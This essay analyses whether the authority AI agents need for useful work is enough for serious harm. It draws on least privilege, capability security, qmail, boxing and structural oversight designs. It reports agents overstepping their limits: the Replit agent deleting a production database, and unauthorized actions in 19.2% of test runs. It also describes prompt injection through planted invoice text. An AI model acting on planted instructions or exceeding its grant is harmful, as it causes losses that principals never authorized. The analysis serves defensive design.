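# The argument that authority useful enough for real tasks is enough for serious harm

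## What the argument claims and the terms it uses

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses its own steps and acts through tools, such as an email account, a payment service or a command line. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six national cyber security agencies, distinguishes agents from generative AI, which produces text or images for people to use, because agents can reason, plan and act without a person stepping in. An agent with no access to anything is harmless but useless, so its principal, the person or organization it acts for, has to decide how much power to give a program that may not do what they want. One view, called "the sufficiency claim" here, is that this decision has no comfortable answer because enough power for valuable work is also enough for serious damage.

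Suppose a firm of forty people runs an agent in its office. The agent answers email from suppliers, pays about $180,000 of invoices a month, and fixes bugs in the code of the firm's ordering website. The email tool that sends a supplier a delivery date can also send that supplier the customer list. The payment tool that settles a genuine invoice can settle a forged one, and a code change can repair the checkout page or make it copy card numbers to a stranger. The firm need not have set anything up carelessly for all this to be true. Written out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

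1. Valuable work requires certain authority. The agent must be able to send the email, pay the invoice, change the code.
2. The same authority permits acts that do serious damage.
3. Removing the authority removes the value of the work.
4. So safety must also come from how the agent chooses to act.

The word "also" in the conclusion matters because someone can accept the argument and still think restrictions are well worth having. How the agent chooses includes both its alignment (its disposition to pursue what the principal wants and stay within what the principal authorized) and its competence (its ability to carry out what it intends without damaging mistakes). An agent that means to pay the right supplier but misreads the account number has failed in competence but not in alignment.

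Even if the damaging acts remain possible, the conclusion follows only if nothing besides the agent's own choices would catch them in time and the firm could not easily absorb the loss. A second program might check payments, for example, or a bank might reverse them. Much of the dispute is about whether these two conditions hold. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) comes close to the opposite conclusion. It argues that training cannot build safe action into a model's weights, and that the remedy is to restrict the agent from outside, at the point where it acts.

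### Permission, authority and least privilege

The argument depends on the term "authority", which in computer security is broader than "permission". Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained* (2003), define permission as what a program may do to the objects it can access directly, and authority as every effect it can cause, directly or through other programs it may interact with. In their example, Alice may read a password file and Bob may not. If Alice sends Bob copies of the text, Bob has authority to read the file without having permission.

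An agent that has no access to a bank account, but has permission to email a bookkeeper who makes any payment it requests, has authority over the account. If the bookkeeper starts telephoning every new supplier before paying, the agent's authority shrinks even though its permissions don't change. Miller and Shapiro therefore distinguish two estimates of authority. The cautious one is based only on who has access to what, and assumes the worst of everyone in between. The tighter one also takes into account the known behavior of some of the programs in between. Authority also differs from authorization, which is what the principal meant to allow. Getting a forged invoice paid is within the agent's authority, even though the principal never meant to allow it.

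The standard advice on how much authority to grant is what Saltzer and Schroeder called least privilege in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", in the wording that Levchenko (2017) reproduces in *Principles*, for a course on computer security. The main purpose was to limit the damage from an accident or error. It also left fewer programs to audit when a question of misuse came up.

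Miller and Shapiro note that the principle of least privilege could mean least permission or least authority, and that the difference is enormous. They compare two Unix commands that copy a file, one of which needs the user's authority over the whole file system while the other needs only two open files. The sufficiency claim concerns least authority. A common tool for limiting a program to least authority is the object capability, an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and gives the right to use it. A program that holds only a capability for one file cannot even request another.

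The companion report to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which more than a hundred contributors from 13 countries helped to write, places least privilege first among ten principles for managing the risks of agents. It describes the principle as a baseline requirement in government frameworks, but not yet an enforceable regulation. China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, for example, recommends that deployers never give agents administrator privileges.

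Applying the principle to an agent is harder than applying it to an ordinary program, because the agent's job isn't known until someone asks for it. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) give the example of a user asking an agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a service for managing code, that the work is finished. The least access the agent needs is to the page for issue 745, with permission to write in its comment box, and to nothing else in the user's session. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs different access. A person or a program has to work out the right access from a sentence of English, perhaps while the agent's working memory already holds text from strangers. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a standing trade-off between giving the agent more access, which helps it perform,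 and giving it less, as it should have under the principle.

Restrictions come in two kinds. Limits on reach determine which resources the agent can touch, for example the operating account but not the reserve account, or the website's code but not the payroll system. Limits on use determine what it may do with those resources, for example that no payment may exceed $5,000 or that money may go only to suppliers already on file. Both reduce authority if the bank or the operating system enforces them. Instructing the agent not to pay strangers does not reduce its authority, since the same payment call would still go through. Jarmak (2026) makes this point about warnings in prompts in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, and adds that an agent with read-only access can still disclose whatever it reads.

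Jarmak also defines blast radius, the usual term for the extent of possible damage, more precisely as everything that one mistake or compromise can affect before a new authorization is required. If one password opens both a database and its backups, the two share a blast radius, even if a diagram shows them as separate. The blast radius also depends on how often new authorization is required. If the office agent needs fresh approval for each payment, the blast radius of one bad decision is a single payment, even though the whole job moves $180,000 a month.

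### The claim in symbols

Let t be a task and A a grant of authority. The worst-case harm under A, written H(A), is the largest loss that any behavior permitted by A could cause. If L(b) is the loss from a behavior b, then

H(A) = the maximum of L(b) over every behavior b that A permits.

A larger grant permits everything that a smaller one inside it permits, and so H can only stay level or fall as the grant shrinks. Let A(t) be the least authority for the task, which is to say its necessary authority; whatever the principal grants beyond that is excess authority. Perfect application of least authority brings the worst case down from H(A) to H(A(t)) and no further. The sufficiency claim is about this floor. For some level of loss D that counts as serious,

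H(A(t)) ≥ D.

The office agent illustrates the inequality. If it controls the whole operating account, which holds $900,000, it can lose up to $900,000 through payments alone. If the firm caps its payments at the month's invoices, it can lose up to $180,000. If it can also pay only suppliers already on file, the worst it can do is make duplicate payments and overpayments to businesses that the firm knows and can ask for refunds, so perhaps $20,000 would never be recovered. These limits remove only authority that the agent doesn't need for paying existing suppliers. But if its job includes taking on new suppliers, it must be able to add payees, and the worst case rises back towards $180,000.

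More than one grant of authority may qualify as A(t). The agent might pay through the bank's own interface or through an accounting package, for example, and neither grant need contain the other. In fairness to critics of the claim, A(t) should then be the sufficient grant with the lowest worst-case harm, so the claim is about the best available way of doing the job, not the usual way. What is available depends on the platform. Jarmak notes that some platforms sell access only in coarse bundles, so an operator who needs one function has to accept ten. The other nine are necessary there, though they would be excess on a platform that sold functions separately.

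*Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) uses a practical concept related to A(t). It assigns each task a "sufficient-authority envelope" and penalizes a model in training only for going beyond it. This changes the authority the model exercises, but H(A) depends on the authority it has. An agent that has learned restraint but can still access the reserve account therefore has the same worst case as before.

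### Some tasks, most tasks, any task

People who assert the sufficiency claim may mean quite different things by it. Take all the tasks valuable enough that someone would pay to have them done, and let s(D) be the share of them for which H(A(t)) is at least D. The claim then comes in three strengths:

- For some valuable tasks: s(D) is above zero.
- For most valuable tasks: s(D) is above one half.
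- For any valuable task: s(D) equals one.

One good example proves the weakest version, and to refute it a critic would have to show that every valuable task has a safe design. A single counterexample refutes the strongest version. For instance, an agent that summarizes the published minutes of a council meeting on one page, and can only show that page to the person who asked, is worth paying for but can do very little damage. A false summary could lead its reader into a bad decision, and a defender could reply that authority includes such effects through people. But this supports the strongest version only if D is set so low that a misprinted newspaper would also count as a serious danger. The middle version depends on how one counts, because most tasks might be harmless while most of the economic value lies in tasks that handle money, customer records or running software.

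As D rises, s(D) can only fall. At a D of $100, nearly all office work meets the condition. At $100,000, the invoice job meets it only if the agent may add payees. At losses that would threaten a large bank or kill people, most single tasks no longer meet it, and those that do are special ones, such as operating a power grid or administering a hospital's systems. The D that counts as serious also depends on who bears the loss. A loss of $180,000 could close the firm of forty people but would matter little to a multinational. Proving the second premise for a small D does not support a conclusion about a large one.

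The unit of work matters just as much. "Pay invoice 4417, for $1,200, to the paper supplier" is a task, and H(A(t)) for it is about $1,200 if the bank enforces the amount and the payee. "Handle our invoices this year" is also a task, but its worst case is in the hundreds of thousands of dollars. A critic can therefore lower the figure by splitting the work into smaller tasks, and a defender can raise it by combining them. The worst case for combined tasks can also exceed the sum of their separate worst cases. Suppose one agent can read the customer list but can't send anything out, and another can send email but has never seen the list. Neither can leak the list, but a single agent doing both jobs could.

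So the size of the task has to depend on what the firm values. If 150 separate payments, each with its own narrow grant, would serve the firm just as well, then the small task is the right unit and the claim looks weak. If the firm is paying for an agent that decides which invoices to pay and when, then splitting the work into separate payments leaves out those decisions. Another system could make them, but that system would then hold the authority.

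### Three routes to the same worst case

An agent can misuse its authority because it has bad aims, makes a mistake, or is hijacked. Hijackers usually use prompt injection, which means planting text in material the agent reads so that the agent treats it as instructions. For example, an attacker might add a line in tiny type to an invoice, saying that the supplier's bank details have changed. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* lists vulnerability to prompt injection among the weaknesses that agents inherit from their underlying language models.

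US agencies make similar distinctions. A request for information from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Federal Register (2026), separates attacks through hostile data, backdoors deliberately planted in the model, and uncompromised models whose behavior still poses a threat, for instance because they pursue misaligned objectives. In October 2026, NIST and two other US agencies published practices for handling incidents in the training and evaluation of agents. According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, they define a "control incident" to include significant actions that neither the operator nor an attacker instructed, such as unauthorized financial transactions. A transfer to a stranger would count if the agent made it unprompted, but would fall into a different category if a prompt injection caused it.

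Distinguishing between the causes helps the people who have to respond, because retraining the model and hunting for an intruder are different jobs. It doesn't change H(A), which is a maximum over everything the grant permits, regardless of cause. If the agent can send $180,000 to a stranger, the worst case is $180,000 whether it schemes, blunders or obeys a forged invoice. This is also why least authority appeals to people who disagree about which route is the most worrying, since a limit enforced outside the agent holds against all of them. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that NIST later asked organizations, in its tenets on agent identity, to keep what an agent is permitted to do separate from what it decides to try.

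The routes differ in how likely they are to lead to the worst case. A mistake usually causes harm in the middle of the possible range, as when the agent pays an invoice twice. But a hijacker, or a capable agent with bad aims, looks for the way to do the most harm.

### Worst-case harm and expected harm

H(A) measures how large the worst-case loss is, not how probable it is. Expected harm accounts for probability by multiplying the loss from each behavior by that behavior's probability and adding up the results. If q is the probability that the agent does anything harmful during a task, expected harm is at most q × H(A). With a worst case of $180,000 and a q of one in 100,000, the firm should expect to lose at most $1.80 per task, and it would be foolish to give up the agent for that. With a q of one in 100, the limit is $1,800, which is more than many of the invoices are worth.

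Least authority reduces H, while alignment and competence affect q and which harmful acts are likely. The sufficiency claim could therefore be true of a task that is still sensible to delegate, if something keeps q small. Test results don't justify assuming that q is small. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), agents went beyond what the user had authorized in 19.2 percent of 6,864 runs, although that figure counts oversteps of every size and doesn't measure losses.

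An attacker complicates the calculation further, because q is then no longer a fixed frequency. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that if a model acts as the guard and correctly refuses unauthorized access 99 percent of the time, an adversary can exploit the remaining 1 percent. An attacker who sends the office agent a hundred different forged invoices, each with an independent 1 percent chance of success, has about a 63 percent chance of getting at least one through. When an attacker can easily keep trying, expected harm moves towards the worst case, and the size of H(A(t)) matters more than one would expect from the agent's average conduct.

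## The case for the claim: the same authority serves good and bad uses

Least authority can reduce the worst case to H(A(t)) but no lower. People who hold the sufficiency claim expect this floor to be high for much valuable work, because the good and bad ways of doing a job usually require the same authority. Long before AI agents were a concern, a programmer who had practiced least privilege and later rejected it made a version of this argument about computer security.

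### A narrower program with the same job

Daniel Bernstein wrote qmail, a program that moves email between computers and that ran on more than a million internet mail servers by 2007. In 1997 he offered $500 to the first person to publish a security hole in it, and ten years later nobody had found one. He had divided the program into parts with restricted privileges, which his documentation recommended as good for security. But in *Some thoughts on security after ten years of qmail 1.0*, Bernstein (2007) wrote that the restrictions had not helped at all. He attributed qmail's record to its having very few bugs and called the principle of least privilege "fundamentally wrong".

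His main example comes from Netscape, an early web browser. Netscape used a small program, the "DNS helper", to query the Domain Name System (DNS), which converts website names into the numerical addresses of machines. Looking up addresses doesn't require reading the user's files, so in 1996 researchers published a way to confine the helper that cut off its access to the local disk. This applied least privilege much as Saltzer and Schroeder had advised. In 2002, a bug was found in libresolv, a library of code for DNS lookups.

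An attacker who exploited the bug could take control of the helper. The confinement still prevented the attacker from opening any file on the disk. But the browser kept using whatever addresses the helper returned, so the attacker could, in Bernstein's words, "steal the user's web connections". When the user typed the name of a bank, the attacker could supply the address of another machine, and the browser would connect to it.

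The researchers had removed a permission that the helper did not need. They could not remove its influence over where the browser connected, because its only function was to supply addresses. In Miller and Shapiro's terms, the helper still had authority over the user's connections, though it had no permission to access them directly. Ignoring the addresses it supplied would have protected the browser from the helper, but the browser could not then have found websites by name.

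"Fundamentally wrong" is nevertheless stronger than the example supports. Bernstein allows that minimizing privilege might reduce the damage from some security holes. If a hijacked helper can't read the disk, the attacker can still steal the user's web connections but not private files, and most users would count that as an improvement. Bernstein doesn't, because he asks only whether a program can violate the user's security requirements, and this one could both before and after it was confined. H(A) measures the size of the harm, which matters to someone deciding whether to run an agent. The example still shows that H(A) has a floor that removing unneeded resources doesn't lower.

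Bernstein accepts the sufficiency claim's second premise, that the same authority permits damage, but rejects the step from there to relying on good behavior. He proposes rebuilding programs so that most of their code cannot do harm however badly it behaves, though he admits that for the DNS helper this would be more invasive than a rule about disk access.

### Confinement and usefulness

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a similar point about AI systems far more capable than people in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He divides the ways of keeping such a system safe into capability control, which limits what it can do, and motivation selection, which shapes its goals. Least authority is a form of capability control, while alignment is the aim of motivation selection.

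The most direct kind of capability control is "boxing", which means minimizing the AI's interaction with the outside world. *Superintelligence 13*, a guide to the chapter for an online reading group, notes that the AI must interact with the world to be useful, so total isolation would prevent its use along with any harm. Once the operators open a channel, even one that carries only text, the AI can affect whatever its readers can affect, like the agent that emails a trusting bookkeeper.

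Bostrom finds the same trade-off in "stunting", which means limiting an AI's abilities and information. It may be hard to stunt a system enough to make it safe and still leave it useful, partly because a strong AI might infer a lot from very little information. The argument therefore applies to knowledge as well as tools. For example, an agent that knows enough about a firm's finances to manage them also knows enough to choose the best time to steal from the firm.

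Bostrom's version is broader than Bernstein's, but it needs a much stronger assumption, that the system can talk anyone into anything. In that case, every channel gives it nearly unlimited authority, and the claim holds for any valuable task at any level of loss. But a text channel to a careful bookkeeper gives rather little authority to an agent no more persuasive than a good salesman. The two versions also differ in timing. According to a summary from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Bostrom holds that developers must have one kind of method or the other in place before an AI becomes superintelligent, since control may be impossible afterwards. A firm with an invoice agent, by contrast, can ask its bank to lower a cap at any time.

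The reading-group guide also questions whether control reduces an AI's usefulness as much as Bostrom suggests. An AI under tight control might be almost as useful as an uncontrolled one that shared its owners' goals, and the guide cites a scheme by the AI researcher Paul Christiano for safely getting answers to some kinds of problems from an unfriendly AI. Where such a scheme works, the third premise (removing the authority removes the value) is false. But this is more plausible for problems whose answers people can use at leisure than for tasks that require acting in the world, such as paying people.

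### Permitted acts and intended acts

The argument covers agents that work roughly as designed, not only hijacked or superintelligent ones. These agents hold valid credentials, which are the passwords or digital tokens that a system checks before it carries out a request. In *Capabilities Can't See Your Agent's Objective*, Snoeck distinguishes an agent's objective, which is what the principal originally asked for, from its intent, which is what the agent has decided to do at a given moment. "Debug this outage" is an objective, and restarting one piece of software is an intent. The objective stays fixed while the intent changes as the agent learns more. A credential determines what the agent may do, but not "whether the agent should still be doing it".

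Suppose an agent has a credential that lets it pay suppliers until the end of the month. On the 10th, the firm cancels an order because the goods are faulty, and tells the agent so by email. If the agent pays for the goods on the 11th anyway, the bank sees nothing unusual, because the account, amount and recipient are the same as they would have been on the 9th. The only difference is that the firm no longer wants the payment made, and the bank has no record of that.

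Snoeck gives the example of a Replit coding agent that deleted a customer's production database using credentials that allowed the deletion. He agrees that its permissions were too broad, but argues that agents sometimes need permissions that broad to do what people ask. Forrester's *Intent Is The New Epicenter Of Agentic Security* similarly criticizes traditional controls for recording an agent's actions but not their purpose.

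Snoeck credits Karl McGuinness with describing this gap in detail. In *From Passports to Power of Attorney*, McGuinness compares a badge, which gets its holder past checkpoints, with a work order, which defines a job, its constraints and when it is complete. In *Agents Don't Need Your Passport, They Need Your Authority*, he uses "authority" much more narrowly than Miller and Shapiro do, to mean something like the work order. It is a right to act for someone else that is tied to a purpose and that the other party can revoke separately. He finds no widely adopted equivalent in companies' current security systems.

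Snoeck somewhat overstates the contrast between agents and older users of credentials, writing that credentials worked for people and ordinary software because their goals stayed the same for as long as the credential lasted. An honest clerk can become an embezzler while the signature on file at the bank stays the same, and firms have had to cope with that for centuries. Agents differ mainly in that their next step is harder to predict and nobody may be watching when they take it.

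A more serious objection is that a firm can write down some of its purposes and have another program enforce them. McGuinness thinks existing policy software could check the conditions on a job once it had them, and that only a component to keep the record is missing. This would deal with the canceled order, since someone could mark it as canceled and the payment system could refuse to pay for it. It would deal less easily with an invoice for "consulting, March" when it's unclear whether anyone did any consulting. Someone would have to read the correspondence and make a judgment, which may be exactly why the firm uses the agent. So Snoeck's argument is strong for judgments the principal delegates but weaker for facts the principal can record in advance.

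Even Snoeck's own agents rely partly on narrow access. The one that prepares him for meetings reads his private messages and the transcripts of his one-to-one conversations. The one that writes a weekly recap for his team has the same tools but reads only public channels and team meetings. That limit alone protects the private conversations from the team agent, however its intent drifts. Snoeck also observes that the owner of a personal agent will notice drift within seconds, whereas nobody is watching an autonomous agent. How much harm an agent can do depends heavily on how long it runs before anyone checks, and when the harm is financial, one can calculate the amount.

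### The floor for an agent that pays bills

A larger firm than the one with forty people might have an agent that pays 200 invoices a month, averaging $5,000 each, from an account holding $20 million. That comes to $1 million a month, or about $50,000 on each of 20 working days. The agent decides which invoices are genuine and whom to pay. Someone checks the books at the end of each day and stops the agent if anything looks wrong. We assume for now that this check always works and that the firm can't recover money it has paid to a thief.

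With full access to the account, the agent can lose the firm $20 million before the first check. If the firm caps each payment at $10,000 and allows 20 payments a day, the agent can lose at most $200,000. These limits still leave room for busy days and for bills of twice the average size. Capping the day's total at the day's genuine bills lowers the worst case to $50,000. Any lower cap would leave bills unpaid. With a cap of $30,000 a day, the firm would fall $20,000 further behind each day and owe its suppliers $400,000 by the end of the month.

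| Limits on the agent | Worst-case loss before a check | Effect on the bills |
|---|---|---|
| None | $20 million | The agent can pay them all |
| $10,000 a payment, 20 payments a day | $200,000 | Only bills over $10,000 have to wait |
| A daily total equal to the day's bills | $50,000 | The agent can pay them all |
| A daily total of $30,000 | $30,000 | $400,000 in arrears after a month |

The result doesn't depend on these particular figures. Let V be the total value that the job requires the agent to pay out between one check and the next. If the agent chooses the recipients, then

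H(A(t)) ≥ V.

Any grant of authority sufficient for the job must permit payments that add up to V. Since the agent chooses the recipients, the grant also permits payments to an accomplice in the same amounts and at the same times. If the firm can't recover the money, it loses V and still owes its suppliers. A limit on the size, number or timing of payments can't rule out the theft without also ruling out the honest work, because the two are identical in those respects.

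The result depends on all of its conditions. If the firm supplies a fixed list of recipients, the agent no longer chooses them freely and the proof fails, which is why the list of approved suppliers worked so well for the smaller firm. If the bank can reverse the payments, V is only the sum at risk until it does so. The daily check also has to catch the theft. If forged invoices pass it for a week, the loss under the tightest cap that still covers the bills is $250,000.

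The tightest cap is also hard to set, because somebody has to know the total of the day's genuine bills. If the agent adds up the invoices and reports the total, a forged invoice for $30,000 raises the cap by $30,000. The total has to come from another source, such as the orders that staff have placed. But if those records also show whom the firm owes, another program could match each payment to an order, and the agent would have much less left to decide.

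More frequent checks lower V. Two checks a day would bring it to about $25,000, and ten would bring it to about $5,000, or one average invoice. V can't fall below the largest single payment unless somebody checks that payment before it goes out, so without such a check, V is at least $40,000 on a day when the agent pays a $40,000 bill for machinery. But a person who examines every payment closely enough to know whether the recipient is genuine is doing a large part of the agent's job.

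The example is mixed evidence for the sufficiency claim. The limits cut the worst case by a factor of 400, and a firm with $20 million in the bank will survive the loss of $50,000. With daily checks that work, the claim is true of this job if D, the loss that counts as serious, is $50,000, and false if D is $100,000. More importantly, the floor grows with the amount of business the agent handles. If the firm gives the agent ten times as many invoices to pay and keeps the daily check, the firm can lose ten times as much.

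### Email and code

An email agent needs freedom of wording much as a payment agent needs a choice of recipients. The firm can limit whom the agent writes to and how often, but suppliers ask about many different things, and an agent limited to approved sentences would be little more useful than a form letter. A grant that lets it answer properly therefore also lets it promise a price the firm can't honor, threaten a supplier's manager, or tell one supplier what another charges. The rough counterpart to the payment result is that an agent that writes freely to outsiders can disclose whatever it has to read to answer them well.

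qmail had the same weakness on a smaller scale. Bernstein points out that a bug in the part that sends messages to other computers would have let an attacker steal and corrupt the system's outgoing mail, even if strong encryption had protected every network connection. That part had to handle the mail in order to send it. He adds that an operating system does nothing to stop one message in a mail-reading program from corrupting the others that the same program handles. An agent that reads a hundred suppliers' emails in one working memory is in a similar position, because a prompt injection in one of them can change what it does with the rest.

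The email case is weaker than the money case in a few ways. It has no minimum dollar loss, since the harm depends on what the agent knows and how people react. A supplier who receives an absurdly generous offer may well call to ask whether it's real. If the agent needs to know only delivery dates, limiting its access to those can make the worst leak trivial. A harmful email also tends to look different from a good one, so a second reader could recognize a threat, whereas a payment to a thief may look exactly like a payment to a supplier. However, a price list leaked to a competitor can't be taken back, while a bank can sometimes reverse a payment.

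Permission to edit code indirectly gives an agent the access of whatever program later runs that code. An agent that may edit the checkout page can get card numbers through the page, even if it can't open the customer database. For the same reason, restricting an agent to unimportant code may help less than one would hope. Bernstein asked the students on a 2004 course to find new security holes, and he published 44. Most were in programs that people wrongly regard as irrelevant to security. In a library for playing movies, for example, a flaw let the maker of a malicious movie file read and modify the viewer's files.

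Firms usually respond by having people or automated tests review each change before it goes live, but a harmful change can still pass. Bernstein was an unusually careful programmer, yet one part of qmail failed to put the required quotation marks around account names with unusual characters, and his tests missed the error because they didn't try such names. The closest qmail came to a security hole was a counter that could overflow, which someone else pointed out to him. Limits on memory happened to keep it harmless, but he thought the same operation could easily have been disastrous in another context. A reviewer who looks only at the changed line can't tell whether the overflow is harmless. These were honest mistakes, and an agent with bad aims could deliberately write code that tests tend to miss.

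Even so, the proof for payments does not carry over to code. A stolen payment can match an honest one in everything the bank can see, but a code change that copies card numbers differs in its text from one that repairs the checkout page, so a perfect reviewer would reject the first and accept the second. The floor for code therefore depends on how good the review is, not on the job alone. The firm can also try a change on a few customers first and undo it if something goes wrong. But the worst case is larger for code. The payment agent can lose one day's bills before the check, while a single bad line of code could expose every card number that passes through the site until someone notices.

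### What the agent's own conduct has to cover

For the invoice agent, least authority removes $19.95 million of a possible $20 million loss. The remaining $50,000 is safe only if the agent pays the right people or another safeguard stops the payments or recovers the money. If the agent saves the firm $5,000 a month in clerical work and has full access to the account, it has to avoid the worst case for 4,000 months on average, or more than 300 years, before the savings cover the loss. With the tightest cap, it has to avoid it for only ten months. Least authority therefore makes the demand on the agent's alignment 400 times easier to meet, which is a strong reason to apply the principle and to doubt that it is "fundamentally wrong".

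Caps do much less to protect the firm against the agent's mistakes, because they block unusual payments and most mistakes probably involve ordinary ones. If the agent misreads an account number and sends an ordinary $5,000 payment to a stranger, every cap in the table that is high enough for the firm's bills would also allow that payment. If the firm can't recover the money, one such mistake in 200 payments would cancel the whole month's saving.

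The same arithmetic applies to a human clerk, who could also steal the $50,000, yet firms employ clerks. They rely partly on the clerk's honesty and partly on the fact that a clerk who steals could lose the job or go to prison. The economist Robin Hanson, as reported in the guide *Superintelligence 13*, thinks people trust their neighbors because of shared institutions of this sort, not because they are confident of sharing values. He would like AIs to be brought into the same institutions. If that worked, an agent might behave well without caring about what its principal wants. Safety would still depend on how the agent chose to act, so the argument's conclusion would stand, but there would be less need for alignment. However, present-day agents have no wages or liberty to lose, and it isn't clear what would take their place.

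Larger sums require an even more reliable agent. Suppose a corporate treasury saves $50,000 a month by using an agent to move $50 million a day to recipients that the agent selects, with one check each evening. Even if the agent's transfers are capped at exactly $50 million a day, it could misdirect the full amount before the check. The losses would exceed the savings if that happened more than once in 1,000 months, or about 83 years.

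## The structural reply: build the work so that misbehavior cannot cause the harm

The $50,000 floor for the bill-paying agent depends on one agent both judging the invoices and choosing whom to pay. Supporters of structural safety reply that the job can be arranged differently, and that a better design would leave the agent unable to do serious harm however badly it behaved. A sponsored post on the website of ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, describes the aim as ensuring that even if an agent misbehaves, "it cannot cause material harm".

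Supporters of the structural reply dispute the second premise, that the authority a task needs also permits serious damage. They can agree that the usual way of doing a job requires dangerous authority, since A(t) depends on the best available way of doing it.

### Two ways to copy a file

Miller and Shapiro compare two Unix commands that show how much design can matter. A user can copy a file by typing `cp foo.txt bar.txt`. The shell, the program that interprets typed commands, passes cp only the two names, and cp has to find and open the files itself. Since the user could have typed any names, cp needs the power to read and write every file that the user can. Miller and Shapiro point out that when names are passed this way, even the least authority cp needs to do its job includes all of the user's authority over the file system.

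The user can get the same result by typing `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`. With the angle brackets, the shell opens both files before cat starts and gives it two file descriptors, which are connections to open files, one for reading and one for writing. cat needs no other access. But on ordinary systems it still runs with all the user's authority, so the user is no safer until someone removes the excess.

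Suppose the user has 10,000 files. A hijacked cp could alter or destroy them all, while a hijacked cat that held only its two descriptors could at worst write rubbish into bar.txt. Someone who had studied only cp would wrongly conclude that copying a file requires enough authority to destroy all the user's files, because cp runs with that much authority.

The same idea applies to agents. *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), from the security company Semgrep, proposes giving an agent a capability to read one document instead of access to a user's whole Google Drive. For example, when a user asks for a summary of the first-quarter reports, the agent gets a token for reading that folder for five minutes. One of the reports contains a planted instruction to delete all files. If the agent obeys, the file server refuses the request because the agent has no token for deleting anything. The planted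 text could still make the summary false. The design is a proposed addition to a protocol that agents use to communicate, so it shows what a platform could offer, not what most of them do.

Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time, kept its customers' billing records in a protected directory. Its compiler, a program that translates code, could write to that directory because it kept statistics there. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. When one user named the billing file, the compiler wrote to it, using authority that the user didn't have. If users had been required to supply an open file instead of a name, they couldn't have supplied the billing file, because they weren't permitted to open it for writing. The compiler wasn't designed to do harm, and the fix wouldn't have required it to judge anyone's intentions.

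### Programs that nobody has to trust

Bernstein wants to make as much code as possible "untrusted", meaning that it can't violate the user's security requirements however badly it behaves.

Bernstein's main example is the part of Sendmail, a widely used mail program, that extracts an email address from a message header. In 2003, Mark Dowd found a bug in it that let an attacker take over an entire mail server by sending it one message. Bernstein would run the same code, bugs included, but allow it only to read the one message it is processing and print one string.

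An attacker who exploits the bug can choose which address the code prints, but anyone who sends a message can already do that by typing the address into the header. The rest of the mail system therefore has to handle whatever string the code prints. If it can handle a hostile sender, it can also handle hijacked code, which can do no more harm than the sender could.

A firm could treat its invoices in much the same way. Suppose a fresh copy of a language model reads each invoice, with no access to anything else, and fills in a form with the supplier's name, the amount and the order number. Text planted in one invoice can corrupt the form for that invoice but can't affect the others. If one agent read all the invoices in the same working memory, it could. However, the comparison with the sender holds for only one invoice at a time, because a model with a systematic fault might misread all 200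 invoices in a month, while a dishonest supplier controls only its own.

Combining information from several sources is harder to make safe. Bernstein advises processing each source separately and merging the results as late as possible. For example, a mail program can keep each message's subject line separate until it displays the list, so that only the code for the final merge has to be trusted. But a firm short of cash has to compare its invoices to decide which to pay first, and that comparison is itself a merge.

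Bernstein admits that he put none of qmail's code into such "prisons", but his former student Ariel Berkman rebuilt a picture viewer as a series of small filters that would be easy to confine. When a program converts a picture from one format to another, the programmer can state exactly what the output may depend on. That is rarely possible when the program decides whom to pay.

### Dividing a large job into roles

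Eric Drexler, writing from the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, applies structural safety to jobs as large as building a factory or developing a drug. He contrasts a "unitary agent", which makes its own plans and acts on them, with an "open agency", in which different systems do different parts of the work:

1. People give a goal to several generative models, which propose a variety of plans.
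2. Separate critics compare the plans and look for faults.
3. People choose a plan with the critics' help.
4. Task-oriented agents carry it out in small steps, each with a schedule and a budget.
5. Independent monitors check the results, and people revise the plan.

A planning model might propose something harmful, but it can't carry it out. An agent that buys equipment can spend money only on its assigned purchase and within the budget for it. Drexler stresses that he is describing roles, not the systems that fill them, so one very capable model could in principle perform them all. He also allows that single agents may be efficient and unproblematic for narrow tasks such as driving a car. He expects the structure to help imperfect alignment techniques work better, but he doesn't claim that alignment is unimportant.

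Drexler's later essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World* is bolder. It compares these structured workflows to human organizations, which carry out ambitious projects by dividing responsibilities among planners, managers and operating units, without any one person understanding everything. He concludes that trust in the results can come from the structure even if no component is reliable on its own, and that the apparent dilemma between limiting capability and relying on alignment then "dissolves". His *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* likewise says that people need advanced AI to make AI safe, but don't have to trust it.

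The analogy with organizations supports the first version better than the second. Organizations accomplish things that no member could be trusted to do alone, but, as with the human clerk, this depends partly on honesty and the threat of punishment. The essay reports no experiment in which a structure of unreliable AI components produced reliable results.

One critic also doubts that choosing among plans gives people much control. Choosing one of eight plans conveys three bits of information about what the chooser wants. Even choosing one of four billion would convey only 32 bits, or four bytes, while a serious plan runs to thousands of bytes. Nearly all the detail therefore comes from the models. The critic suggests that people give feedback on a series of drafts instead, which would convey far more. Counting bits understates the value of choosing when the danger is obvious, since one bit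 is enough to reject a plan to rob a bank. The objection matters more when a plan looks sensible and the harm is in the details.

### Checking actions outside the model

*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* gives a reason for putting the safeguard at the point of action instead of in the model. Companies have trained chatbots to refuse requests for harmful text, such as instructions for a crime, which can work because the harm is in the text itself. But the same command to delete user 7731 is harmless if the account's owner asked for it and harmful if a stranger planted the request.

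The paper writes auth(a) for the authority an action a uses and A for the authority the user granted. An action stays within the grant if auth(a) ⊆ A, meaning that it uses only authority the user granted. Since A doesn't appear in the text of the command, the paper concludes that safe action "cannot be installed in weights", the numbers that training adjusts. A program outside the model should hold a record of A and check each proposed action against it. The program can then allow the action, narrow it or refer it to a person.

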